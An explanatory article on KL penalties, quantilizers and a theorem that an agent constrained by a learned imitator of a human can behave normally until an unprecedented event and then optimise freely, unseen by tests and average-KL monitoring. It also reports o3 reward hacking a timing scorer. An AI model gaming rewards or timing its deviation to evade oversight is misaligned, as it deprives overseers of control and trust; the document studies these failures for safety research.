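# Can a reinforcement learning agent exploit a predictive model of a human used as its safety constraint?

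## What it means to tie an agent to a reference policy

In reinforcement learning, a computer system called an agent takes actions, a program or another model returns a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that brought high reward more likely. The agent's policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far. An action might be a motor command for a robot, and for a language model it is a token (a word or part of a word). The language model is itself the policy, since it turns the text so far into probabilities for the next token.

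Designers can rarely write down a reward that measures exactly what they want, so they train on an approximation, called a proxy reward. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models from human judgements, calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective". Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward in ways that do not serve the designers' purpose. The evaluation group METR described a clear case in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). It asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program for a graphics processor. o3 wrote a program that searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring code had already computed, returned that answer, and disabled the mechanism the scorer needed to time it properly. METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan matched the user's intention, and it answered no every time.

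A common precaution is to choose a reference policy, whose behaviour the designers have some reason to accept, and penalise the agent as its action probabilities move away from it. In language-model training, the reference is usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began, which learned by predicting human text. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, argue that a capable agent can keep this penalty low and still act as no human would. They also write that all cutting-edge language models use the penalty. That claim is now too strong, since *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent training runs leave it out.

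Besides its role in safety, the penalty keeps a language model's output varied and fluent. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that a model trained on reward alone would end up producing the single highest-scoring text every time, even if the reward were perfect. Developers would therefore want the penalty even if it did nothing for safety, so its wide use is weak evidence that it stops a strong optimiser.

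### A predictor used as a policy

Suppose an office worker writes emails to clients and can either ask a manager to check each draft or send it straight away. This worker always asks. The worker's behaviour is the trusted policy, which the designers would like the agent to stay close to. "Trusted" here means only that the designers trust the worker to avoid the particular harm at issue, in this case sending unchecked emails. The worker may be slow, or a poor writer.

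The designers cannot put the worker inside the training loop, so they train a model to predict what the worker does. For each recorded decision, the model assigns a probability to each action, and its log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the action the worker took. The loss is 0.01 if that probability was 99%, 0.69 if it was 50%, and 4.6 if it was 1%. Training adjusts the model to lower its average loss. Over many decisions, the average is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true frequencies, so overconfident predictions do not reduce it.

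We can use this forecaster to choose actions without further training. We give it the current situation, sample an action from its predicted probabilities, add that action to the record, and repeat. Researchers call the result behaviour cloning. The learned model is then the reference policy, a stand-in for the worker.

### KL divergence and its two directions

The usual measure of how far one policy is from another is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For policies P and Q choosing among actions a, it is

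KL(P || Q) = Σ P(a) · ln( P(a) / Q(a) ).

KL(P || Q) is the logarithm of the ratio of P's probability for an action to Q's, averaged over the actions P takes. It is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural and in bits if it is base 2, and one bit is about 0.693 nats. The divergence is zero when the policies are identical and positive otherwise. Cohen and colleagues interpret it as the evidence for P that an observer should expect to collect when P is choosing the actions but the observer doesn't know whether P or Q is.

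Let the reference policy give 99% to asking and 1% to sending, and let an agent do each half the time. Then

KL(agent || reference) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.01) ≈ 1.61 nats,

KL(reference || agent) = 0.99 · ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.5) ≈ 0.64 nats.

The order matters because each figure is an average over the first-named policy's actions. If the reference gave sending a probability of exactly zero, the first figure would become infinite, since half of the agent's actions would have zero probability under the reference. The second would rise only to 0.69.

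Training a predictor and constraining an agent use different directions of KL divergence. *SequenceMatch* (2023) gives the standard result that a predictor's expected log loss equals KL(data || model) plus a constant that does not depend on the model. Lowering the log loss therefore lowers KL(trusted || reference). The safety constraint limits KL(agent || reference). The designers want a third quantity, KL(agent || trusted), to be small.

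An agent close to the reference need not be close to the trusted policy. The worker never sends an unchecked email, and the reference gives that action 1%. KL(trusted || reference) is then 0.01 nats, so the reference looks like an excellent copy. An agent that always sends is 4.6 nats from the reference and infinitely far from the worker. If better training cuts the reference's error to one in a million, KL(trusted || reference) drops to a millionth of a nat, but the agent's divergence from the reference rises only to 13.8 nats. Cohen and colleagues give a two-line proof that the trusted policy and the agent can both have arbitrarily small divergence from the reference while the agent's divergence from the trusted policy is infinite. This is possible because KL divergence, unlike an ordinary distance, doesn't guarantee that two things close to a third are close to each other.

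The second mismatch is in which situations the KL divergence is averaged over. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) finds that, for a teacher and a student model, KL(teacher || student) averages over situations the teacher reaches, while KL(student || teacher) averages over those the student reaches. In the office, the predictor's training covers situations the worker got into, but the agent may steer into others. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns of a related problem in plain behaviour cloning, where a model with low error on the expert's situations can have large error on those its own actions bring about.

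### The penalised objective and its solution

Write π for the agent's policy, π_ref for the reference policy and r(y) for the reward of an output y, which may be a single action or a whole text. The regularised agent maximises

E[ r(y) ] − β · KL(π || π_ref),

where the expectation is over the agent's own outputs and β is a positive number, the price in reward of one nat of divergence. If nothing else restricts the policy, the solution has a closed form:

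π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the short derivation. Write the objective as a sum over outputs, add a Lagrange multiplier for the requirement that the probabilities sum to one, and set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero. What comes out is ln π(y) = ln π_ref(y) + r(y)/β + constant, and exponentiating both sides gives the formula. Korbak and colleagues read it as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/β) in the place of the evidence.

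Suppose the proxy reward gives 1 for sending at once and 0 for asking, perhaps because somebody decided to reward speed. The formula then gives these probabilities that the optimal agent sends without a check:

| β | Reference gives sending 1% | Reference gives sending one in a million | Reference gives sending zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.0003% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.015% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 2.2% | 0 |
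| 0.05 | over 99.99% | 99.8% | 0 |

The last column shows the main appeal of KL divergence as a safety device. An action that the reference rules out stays ruled out, whatever the reward. In every other column, a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty, which grows only logarithmically as the reference probability shrinks. At β = 0.1, a reward advantage of about 0.46 is enough to make an action with 1% reference probability as likely as the alternative. Language models seldom offer the protection of the last column because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes, they give nearly every token some probability. A whole text can therefore have an extremely low probability that is still above zero.

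The formula describes an ideal optimiser. Real training only approximates it, and sometimes optimises a different objective. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that one popular way of putting the KL term into the training loss gives a biased gradient, so training does not optimise the intended objective. The closed form shows what behaviour the stated constraint permits, but a weak or faulty training run may never find that behaviour.

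### How small costs add up over an episode

The KL divergence between an agent's policy and a reference policy over a whole episode is the expected sum of their KL divergences at each step, with the histories drawn from the agent's own behaviour. This chain rule holds because the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each conditional on what came before, and the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) states the rule for language models, where each step is a token.

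A KL budget caps this total. In their experiments, Cohen and colleagues gave agents 10 or 20 nats for an episode of 256 tokens. Twenty nats averages only about 0.08 nats a token, but the chain rule doesn't require an even spread. While the agent acts exactly as the reference would, each step adds zero to the total, so the agent can use the whole budget at one later moment. Twenty nats is enough to force a sequence of actions to which the reference gives a chance of about one in 485 million.

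A fixed penalty of β per nat sets no total budget for divergence, but it also lets the agent choose when to deviate. The penalty per nat is the same at the first step as at the two-hundredth, so the agent loses nothing by waiting until deviation earns the most reward.

The penalty for an action also depends on the history, which includes the agent's own actions. The first unchecked email incurs a large penalty when the reference gives it a probability of 1%. After six in a row, a good predictor will give a seventh a fairly high probability, because people who have done something six times tend to keep doing it. The agent's earlier emails have changed the reference's predictions, so the later ones incur a much smaller penalty than the first.

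### Averaging over candidate models

So far the leftover 1% has been an assumption. An idealised predictor, the Bayesian imitator, helps explain why a careful predictor would have one. It starts with many candidate models of the person and a prior weight for each. After every observed action, it multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that the candidate gave to that action, then rescales the weights to sum to one. Its prediction is the average of the candidates' predictions, weighted by their current weights.

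Suppose an imitator starts with two candidates, equally weighted. One describes a worker who always asks, and the other describes a worker who sends one email in ten unchecked. After 20 emails, all of them checked, the second candidate still has about 11% of the weight, so the imitator gives an unchecked email a probability of 1.1%. After 100 checked emails, this probability is about three in a million. It keeps falling but never reaches zero, which is correct, because the second worker could by luck produce any finite run of checked emails.

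The imitator predicts the human very well. It gives any record at least the true candidate's probability multiplied by that candidate's prior weight. KL(trusted || imitator), summed over an unlimited future, therefore cannot exceed the logarithm of one over that prior weight. With two equally weighted candidates, the total is at most about 0.69 nats. This bound guarantees accurate prediction of the human, but it does not limit how an agent could use the probability the imitator still gives to other behavior.

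Two candidate models are too few to capture a real person, so one needs a very large class of models and a rule for setting their prior weights. Cohen and colleagues use the most general rule available, Solomonoff induction, which includes every model that a computer program can express and gives each a weight of about 2 to the power of minus the program's length in bits. The length of the shortest program that specifies something is its description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, written K. Its exact value depends on the programming language, which must be fixed in advance. "Always reply with an empty message" has a tiny description length, while a faithful model of a particular office worker has an enormous one. Each extra bit halves the prior weight, so the rule is a precise form of Occam's razor, which favours the simpler hypothesis, other things being equal.

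No computer can carry out this calculation in full, and no language model is designed to. It describes prediction done as carefully as possible. It also puts simplicity and divergence on one scale, because a weight of 2 to the minus 29 corresponds to roughly 20 nats. The central theorem of Cohen and colleagues uses this scale to bound the KL divergence of near-optimal behaviour from the reference policy by a few description lengths.

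### Three questions that are easy to run together

Whether the human is trustworthy doesn't depend on how accurately the model predicts them. If the worker sometimes leaks client files, a perfect copy of the worker will sometimes leak them too, and more training data won't prevent it.

KL(trusted || reference) measures how well the model copies the worker, and one can test it by comparing the model's predictions with what the worker does next. A reference that gets one action in a million wrong passes this test easily, and someone who only samples from it would go through about a million emails, on average, before seeing the mistake.

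The constraint may not hold against an optimiser, which searches all the actions the reference leaves possible for the one that scores highest. It can choose an action with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference if the reward outweighs the 13.8-nat penalty. Some proposals limit the search itself. Quantilizers, for example, sample from the best-scoring fraction of the reference distribution instead of taking the maximum. Cohen and colleagues grant that the human is safe and that the predictor is as good as a predictor can be, and base their whole argument on the optimiser.

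## The view that a trusted reference policy limits harm

An office worker makes plenty of small mistakes but rarely does anything disastrous. If an agent can make any given action only somewhat more likely than the worker does, its disasters will be rare too. This argument is appealing because nobody has to list the disasters in advance or penalize them in the reward. Most of the theory assumes that the reference policy is the trusted policy itself, not a prediction of it.

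### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, made the argument precise in a paper for a 2016 workshop. She proposed an agent called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes as a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

A quantilizer has one setting, a fraction q. It ranks the available actions by expected reward and keeps actions from the top down until their reference probabilities add up to q. Then it picks one of these at random, in proportion to the reference probabilities. With q = 0.01, it acts as the worker does in their best 1% of cases. With q = 1 it copies the worker, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser.

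The proof of its guarantee is short. An action inside the group gets a probability of π_ref(a)/q, because the group's reference probabilities add up to q and dividing by q makes them add up to one. An action that straddles the edge of the group gets less than this, and an action outside gets nothing. Writing Q for the quantilizer's policy, we have for every action

Q(a) ≤ π_ref(a) / q.

Now let c(a) be the cost of an action, meaning any harm that the reward leaves out. It can be any function that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and summing over all actions gives

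Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ π_ref(a) · c(a).

The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the reference policy's, whatever the cost function. If it draws from the top 10%, its expected cost is at most 10 times the reference's, and if it draws from the top 1%, at most 100 times. If we set the cost to 1 for a harmful action and 0 for any other, the probability of harm is at most p/q, where p is its probability under the reference.

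No other policy with this guarantee earns more reward than a quantilizer. If a policy gave some action more than 1/q times its reference probability, a cost function that is positive for that action alone would break the guarantee. So every policy that satisfies the guarantee for all cost functions obeys the same cap on each action. A quantilizer earns the most reward possible under this cap because it starts with the best action and gives each action as much probability as the cap allows until none is left.

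MIRI gives the example of a system that is meant to cure cancer but could reduce cancer rates by giving people some other terminal illness. Hardly any human would try this, so the plan has a tiny probability under the reference policy, and a quantilizer will rarely choose it, however well it scores.

The forum comment *Explained simply quantilizers* describes an easier version, which draws N actions from the reference policy and takes the best. The chosen action must be one of the N draws, so the probability of choosing any given action is at most N times its probability under the reference policy. This is the quantilizer's cap with N in place of 1/q.

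The theorem accounts for hidden harms but not hidden benefits. Ryan Carey examined that assumption in *When to use quantilization* (2019) by splitting what the designers want into an explicit reward and an implicit one that they left out. If the implicit part can only do harm, quantilizing gives the best guarantee. If the harm cannot exceed some modest size, the designers may do better to maximise the explicit reward and accept the harm. If the implicit part can be hugely good or hugely bad, only plain imitation guarantees anything. The worker's actions might sometimes do great harm and sometimes do enough good to balance it out, and a quantilizer could keep the harm while selecting against the good. Carey thinks this last case fits a fully general, autonomous task, but he leaves open whether any narrower tasks are worth quantilizing.

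### When some of the rewards are false

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues studied how a quantilizing agent performs when the reward it observes is sometimes wrong. In their model, each state has a true reward and an observed reward, both between 0 and 1, and the two differ in "corrupt" states. One of their examples is a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets over and over, which earned it a high score even though it lost every race.

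Everitt and colleagues measured regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than an agent that knows everything. If any state may be corrupt, meaning that its observed reward differs from its true reward in any way, every agent has a worst-case regret of at least half the maximum. They then assumed that at most m of n states are corrupt, that high true rewards are common, and that the agent can reach any state and stay there. Under these assumptions, an agent that maximises observed reward can still miss nearly all the true reward. A Bayesian agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about the true reward can too, because it still settles on the state that looks best, and that state may be corrupt.

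The quantilizing agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. Under the assumptions, at least (1 − δ)n of the n states qualify, so the chance of picking one of the m corrupt states is at most m/((1 − δ)n). If the agent picks an uncorrupted state, it earns at least δ per step. The best choice of δ is 1 − √(m/n), which keeps the regret per step to at most 1 − (1 − √(m/n))². With one corrupt state in a thousand, this bound is about 0.06.

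Everitt and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 squares. One corrupt square showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, and four goal squares had a true reward of 0.9. They compared the quantilizing agent with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, over 100 runs of a million steps. Q-learning averaged an observed reward of 0.92 and a true reward of 0.01. The quantilizing agent with δ = 0.8 averaged about the same observed reward and a true reward of 0.77, though its results varied widely between runs. With only one goal square, high rewards are rare, so the theorem's assumption fails, and the agent's true reward fell to 0.05.

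This experiment involves no human. The agent picks uniformly at random from high-scoring states, and it is protected only because few of them are corrupt. A quantilizer's protection depends on the distribution it samples from. Picking uniformly from high-scoring policies would protect the agent much less, because many different policies may collect their reward from the same corrupt state.

### The KL penalty in language models

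Language-model developers adopted a different limit. Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI used a KL penalty in 2019 when they trained GPT-2 on human preferences. Stiennon and colleagues kept it in 2020 for a summarization model, and Ouyang and colleagues kept it in 2022 for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The reward came from a second model trained to predict people's ratings. That model's scores became unreliable on text unlike its training data, and the penalty kept the language model's output close to text it could score reliably.

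The Bayesian reading that Korbak and colleagues gave of the penalty also covers the training itself. If π* is the solution of the penalised objective, then for any policy π the objective equals

β · ln Z − β · KL(π || π*).

The first term is the same for every policy, so maximising the objective means bringing π as close as possible to π*. Statisticians call this variational inference, a standard way to approximate a Bayesian posterior. The trained policy's output is then roughly what the trusted person would have written, given that the result turned out well.

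Strong evidence can move a posterior far from its prior, but a bounded reward limits how far. If the total reward always lies within a range of width R, with minimum r_min, then Z is at least exp(r_min/β), so π*(y)/π_ref(y) never exceeds exp(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, no output becomes more than about 22,000 times as likely as under the reference. A fixed penalty with a bounded reward therefore gives the exact optimum a quantilizer's guarantee, with exp(−R/β) in place of q. This is the best theoretical argument for the usual practice, but it weakens quickly as rewards accumulate. If an agent can earn up to 1 at each of 256 steps, then R = 256 and, with the same β, the cap is exp(2560), which is too large to be a useful limit.

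The guarantee also depends on the randomness that the KL term preserves. Carey considers an agent that subtracts a penalty for improbable actions from the reward and always takes the action with the highest score. Such an agent tends to settle on one action, and the hidden harm it can cause has no limit.

### What a KL budget guarantees about a rare event

A KL budget leaves β free, which makes its guarantee much weaker. Suppose a bad event has probability p under the reference policy and x under the agent. We can sort all possible courses of action into those that include the event and those that don't. By the chain rule, the full KL divergence is the divergence between the two-way splits, plus the weighted divergences within each group, which cannot be negative. An agent with a budget of b nats must therefore satisfy

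x · ln(x/p) + (1 − x) · ln((1 − x)/(1 − p)) ≤ b.

An agent can use the whole budget by changing how often the event happens and otherwise acting as the reference would, both when the event happens and when it doesn't. The inequality is therefore the best guarantee that a KL budget alone can give. It also implies a simpler bound, that x is at most (b + 0.69)/ln(1/p), where 0.69 is about the natural logarithm of 2.

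If an event has a reference probability p of one in a billion and the budget is 10 nats, the agent can cause the event with a probability of up to 0.52, since ln(1/p) is about 20.7. A quantilizer with q = e⁻¹⁰ also stays within 10 nats, because the logarithm of its probability ratio never exceeds ln(1/q) = 10. But it causes the event with a probability of at most 1/q, or about 22,026, times the reference probability, which is about 0.000022.

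| Reference probability of the event | Most a quantilizer with q = e⁻¹⁰ allows | Most a 10-nat budget allows |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.022 | 0.76 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.000022 | 0.52 |
| 10⁻¹² | 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.39 |
| 10⁻¹⁸ | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.25 |

The difference arises because a KL budget limits the average of a log-ratio, while a quantilizer limits the largest ratio. An agent that causes the one-in-a-billion event 52% of the time has made it about 516 million times as likely. The logarithm of that factor is about 20 nats, but the event happens only about half the time, so the average is roughly 10. Because of the logarithm, making the event a billion times rarer under the reference, from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹⁸, only halves the probability the budget allows. Even a budget of a hundredth of a nat would let a one-in-a-billion event happen about once in 1,250 episodes.

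These figures are worst cases. An agent will use its budget this way only if the bad event earns more reward than anything else it could do with 10 nats. A defender of KL budgets has to argue that the bad event usually won't earn the most reward, whereas the quantilizer's guarantee holds regardless of the reward.

### Where the trusted distribution comes from

A quantilizer needs a good copy of the worker to sample from, but Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* calls the existing methods for imitating a person's written answers "not entirely satisfactory".

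Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, addressed this difficulty in a series of early essays. *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, on Arbital, describes a game with three players: Hugh, a human who carries out a task; Arthur, an AI system that tries to produce output that could pass for Hugh's; and Eva, a second AI system that tries to tell them apart. The game rewards Arthur for fooling Eva and rewards no player for consequences in the outside world. Hugh is very unlikely to do anything catastrophic, so if Eva can recognise a catastrophe, causing one would reveal that the output was Arthur's.

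Copying a person can be harder than doing the person's job, so in Christiano's proposal Hugh completes the task in a way that Arthur can copy. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, also on Arbital, illustrates the problem with a video game in which the human sometimes collects a star and the AI system cannot learn to. Eva learns that any player who collects a star is human. Arthur then trains to collect stars and may end up with very few points, though it could have scored as well as the human. The human can fix this by no longer collecting stars.

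Christiano has the human design a trusted policy that a machine can learn, and uses it as the reference in place of the human's ordinary habits. This should make the copy more accurate. The method works only for tasks that the human and the machine can both do in ways Eva cannot distinguish. Christiano suggests that human demonstrators could use AI assistants to extend this range of tasks, but he calls it an open question how far this goes.

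### Choosing q, and what a quantilizer might build

The right value of q depends on the reference policy's average hidden cost, which the designers cannot observe. If that cost is at most k, a quantilizer guarantees a net value of its expected reward minus k/q. Suppose the worker's emails score 0.5 on average, while the best tenth average 0.8 and the best hundredth 0.9. If k = 0.001, the guarantee is 0.50 for plain imitation, 0.79 for q = 0.1 and 0.80 for q = 0.01. If k = 0.01, the guarantees are 0.49, 0.70 and −0.10. Designers who underestimate k tenfold could therefore choose the worst of the three settings, believing it to be the best. They cannot detect the error from the reward, because it omits the costs that k bounds.

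The theorem also covers only a single choice, and Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Suppose a language model quantilizes each token separately with q = 0.5. It can at most double the probability of each token, but over 256 tokens it can multiply the probability of the whole text by up to about 10⁷⁷. It could therefore build a harmful text from tokens that are each quite ordinary. Designers can avoid this by quantilizing whole texts or plans, but with q = e⁻¹⁰ they would need to sample and score about 22,000 complete plans to find one good enough. *Quantilization*, an encyclopedia entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

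A quantilizer might also build another agent to do its work. MIRI raises this problem for any agent that aims for "good enough", since building a maximiser is an effective way to get a good-enough result. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will rarely delegate in this way if the reference policy is very unlikely to.

How well a trusted reference policy limits harm depends on whose behaviour it describes. Software engineers, for example, routinely write and run optimising programs. If some of the reference's likely actions involve building a new system, the ones that build a strong maximiser may well rank highest. The definition of a quantilizer doesn't make it favour successors that quantilize, because q governs how it chooses among actions and isn't part of the reward it uses to rank them. Its expected harm is still at most 1/q times the expected harm from what the engineers would have done,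 but if their own projects carry some risk of catastrophe, 1/q times that risk may be far too much.

### Measuring how rare a harmful action is

All these guarantees depend on p, which developers can only estimate. If they sample the reference policy n times and never see the bad event, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that p is below about 3/n. Keeping the agent's probability of the event below 1% with a quantilizer at q = e⁻¹⁰ requires p to be below about 4.5 × 10⁻⁷, which roughly 6.6 million samples without the event would establish. With a 10-nat budget, p must be below about 10⁻⁴³⁷, which no feasible number of samples could establish.

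Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested ways to estimate probabilities too small for direct sampling. Using language models with one, two and four layers, they estimated how often a particular rare token would be the model's top choice for the next token on random inputs. They first ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true frequencies, and chose tokens with frequencies between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then gave each estimation method only 65,536 model runs.

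Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the rare token, then corrects the estimate for the bias the search introduces. Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the model's activations and extends it into the tail. Both did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling tended to do best. But importance sampling has to find an example of the rare behaviour, so it is likely to fail when examples are very hard to find, which is why Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation.

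Wu and Hilton use importance samplers to make rare outputs common enough to study. The samplers weight each input by its original probability times exp(score/T). Wu and Hilton note that this distribution maximises the expected score minus T times the KL divergence from the original, so it has the same form as the optimal policy of a KL-penalised agent. Such an agent likewise makes rare actions more common when its reward favours them.

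The experiments fall some way short of what a safety constraint would need. They concern single tokens, small models and inputs made of randomly chosen tokens. The randomness is in the input, whereas p is the chance that the reference policy itself takes a harmful course of action. A follow-up, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), keeps the same setting and range of probabilities.

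In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied harms closer to those that worry developers, such as help with dangerous chemical synthesis. For each query they estimated the probability that the model would respond with the harmful behaviour, and found that the largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries. They used that trend to forecast harmful behaviour across up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. Extrapolating that far would take a developer from a million queries to a billion. A quantilizer's guarantee becomes useful at that scale, but the 10-nat budget requires a scale hundreds of orders of magnitude larger.

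## The view that a predictor of a human can be exploited

A quantilizer or a KL budget limits harm only if the reference policy rarely causes it. When the reference is a learned predictor of a human, its rare behaviour reflects both the human's habits and behaviour that the training data hasn't ruled out. Cohen and colleagues argue that, in a new situation, the predictor gives the behaviour that hasn't been ruled out enough probability for an agent to follow a complete reward-maximising policy within the constraint.

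They argue that policies earning nearly the highest possible reward have short descriptions, and that a Bayesian imitator is especially slow to rule out behaviour with a short description when something is happening for the first time.

### Close to the predictor, infinitely far from the human

By Proposition 1 in their paper, KL(human || predictor) and KL(agent || predictor) can both be arbitrarily small while KL(agent || human) is infinite.

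Suppose the office worker never sends an unchecked email, the predictor gives that action a probability of one in 1,000, and the agent does it once in 500 emails. The first two divergences are then 0.0010 and 0.0004 nats, and the third is infinite. If the predictor's and the agent's rates were both ten times smaller, the first two divergences would also be about ten times smaller, but the third would still be infinite.

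This isn't very alarming so far. The agent in the example misbehaves once in 500 emails, and an infinite divergence doesn't measure how much harm that does. Proposition 1 rules out a guarantee that designers might have hoped for, but Cohen and colleagues need Theorem 1 to show that an agent constrained by the predictor could do something disastrous.

### What Theorem 1 claims

In this setting, a history alternates between actions and observations, and a Solomonoff mixture ξ predicts both. Its action predictions form the Bayesian imitator, which serves as the reference policy, and its observation predictions form the agent's model of the world. The proxy reward is a utility function U that scores each complete history of a fixed length. V* is the highest expected utility, under ξ, that any policy can achieve from the current history h.

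An event is a set of histories. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) also uses this formalism. An event happens when the history enters the set, and it is unprecedented if no earlier stage of the history was in the set. For example, "the manager's first out-of-office reply has just arrived" and "the history is now a million steps long" both describe events.

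Suppose that an event E happens for the first time when the history is h. For any target v below V*, there is then a policy π whose expected utility exceeds v and whose total divergence from the imitator, over all the actions still to come, satisfies

KL(π || ξ) < Δ bits, where Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ(h)) + d.

Here K is description length, and ξ(h) is the probability the mixture assigned to the history before any of it happened. The constant d depends on the programming language but not on U, E or the history.

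The human affects this bound only through ξ(h), so the bound is much the same for a cautious worker as for a reckless one. The number of remaining actions matters only through the few bits needed to state the horizon inside U, so the bound on total divergence is barely larger for a hundred million actions than for a hundred. Cohen and colleagues also define the divergence by its worst case over observations, so the bound holds whatever the environment does next.

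The theorem shows only that such a policy exists. But an agent that maximises utility within a budget of Δ bits could choose this policy, so the policy it does choose must have at least as much expected utility. The constraint therefore barely reduces the agent's reward.

### The proof

Each candidate model in the mixture is a program that outputs probabilities for the next action. Cohen and colleagues build a switching model from every candidate, including those that describe the human badly. A switching model is a longer program that runs the original candidate until E happens and then runs an optimiser for U.

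A switching model contains the original program, a description of E, a description of U, a rule for when the optimiser should stop searching, and fixed code that joins these parts. It is at most Δ bits longer than the original program. The optimiser's knowledge of the world adds only a constant number of bits, because the optimiser uses ξ as its world model, and a short program can define ξ and apply it to the history.

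The third term in Δ comes from the program's stopping rule. Finding the exact optimum would take unlimited time, so the program searches for better policies until its estimate of their utility passes a preset threshold. It cannot reliably estimate a policy's expected utility from below, but it can do so for the expected utility multiplied by the probability of the history. The threshold is therefore v · ξ(h), and the program has to contain that number.

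Each extra bit halves the prior weight, so every switching model starts with more than 2^(−Δ) of its original's weight. Until E happens, a switching model and its original give the same probability to every action, so the ratio of their weights stays the same. Since the posterior weights of all the originals add up to one, the switching models together must hold more than 2^(−Δ) of the posterior weight when E happens. Cohen and colleagues build a switching model for every candidate so that this step works without knowing which candidate is right.

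After E, all the switching models make the same prediction, namely the optimiser's policy π*. The imitator's prediction is a weighted average that includes them, so for every sequence of future actions a,

ξ(a) > 2^(−Δ) · π*(a).

The logarithm of π*(a)/ξ(a) is therefore below Δ bits for every sequence, and so is its average, which is the KL divergence.

Δ bits is about 0.69Δ nats. The preprint of the paper gives the bound as Δ divided by log 2, which is 1.44Δ if the logarithm is natural. This upper bound is valid but about twice as large as the one the proof establishes in nats. With base-2 logarithms, log 2 equals one and the two bounds are the same.

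The last inequality has a consequence for quantilizers that isn't stated in the theorem. It caps the ratio π*(a)/ξ(a) for every sequence, not just on average, and a quantilizer's guarantee depends on the same kind of cap. A rule that allows ratios of up to 2^Δ would therefore allow π*. The cap helps only against behaviour that is rare enough under the reference, and here the imitator would follow the optimiser with probability greater than 2^(−Δ).

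### A switch that costs 20 bits

Suppose the worker has always asked the manager to check each email, and one day the manager's first out-of-office reply arrives. The true worker would wait for the manager to come back. The imitator has never seen this situation, so it has to consider that the worker might wait, ask somebody else, or start sending emails unchecked. One switching model describes a worker who asks the manager until the first out-of-office reply and from then on does whatever earns the most reward.

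If this model is 20 bits longer than the best ordinary model of the worker, its relative weight is 2^(−20), or about one in a million. An agent that follows it incurs a total penalty of at most 20 × 0.693 ≈ 13.9 nats, or about 0.0014 nats per token over 10,000 tokens, even though the worker would never act this way.

Nearly all of the cost comes at the start. Suppose the ordinary models give each of the agent's actions a probability of 1%, while the switching model predicts them with certainty. The imitator then reacts to the agent's actions as follows:

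| Action after the event | Probability the imitator gives it | Cost in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.0% | 4.61 |
| 2nd | 1.0% | 4.60 |
| 3rd | 1.9% | 3.94 |
| 4th | 49% | 0.71 |
| 5th | 99% | 0.01 |
| All later actions together | almost 100% | under 0.001 |

Each strange action is evidence for the switching model, and after four of them that model dominates the prediction. The imitator then predicts that the agent will behave like an optimiser, so the penalty for doing so disappears. If the ordinary models had assigned the first action zero probability, the agent would have incurred the full penalty of 13.9 nats on that action and none afterwards.

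Testing the imitator on the worker's real behaviour would not reveal a misplaced probability of one in a million. A developer monitoring the agent's average KL divergence per token over a long run would also see a value close to zero.

### Waiting for something new

Cohen and colleagues point out that copying the imitator uses none of the budget, so an agent can behave normally until a simple unprecedented event occurs, and only then begin to optimise. Tests run before then would reveal nothing wrong, because the agent's behaviour would have the same distribution as the imitator's.

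Proposition 2 shows that simple events can still be unprecedented even after a great deal of experience. As t increases, the description length of the simplest event that first occurs after time t grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity, including log t and log log t.

The proof uses only the length of the history. The statement "The history is now T steps long" first becomes true at step T, and its description length is within a constant of K(T). Some very large numbers, such as ten to the power of ten billion, have very short descriptions, and there is such a number above any t. Leonid Levin and Alexander Zvonkin proved in 1970 that the length of the shortest description among all numbers above t grows very slowly as t increases.

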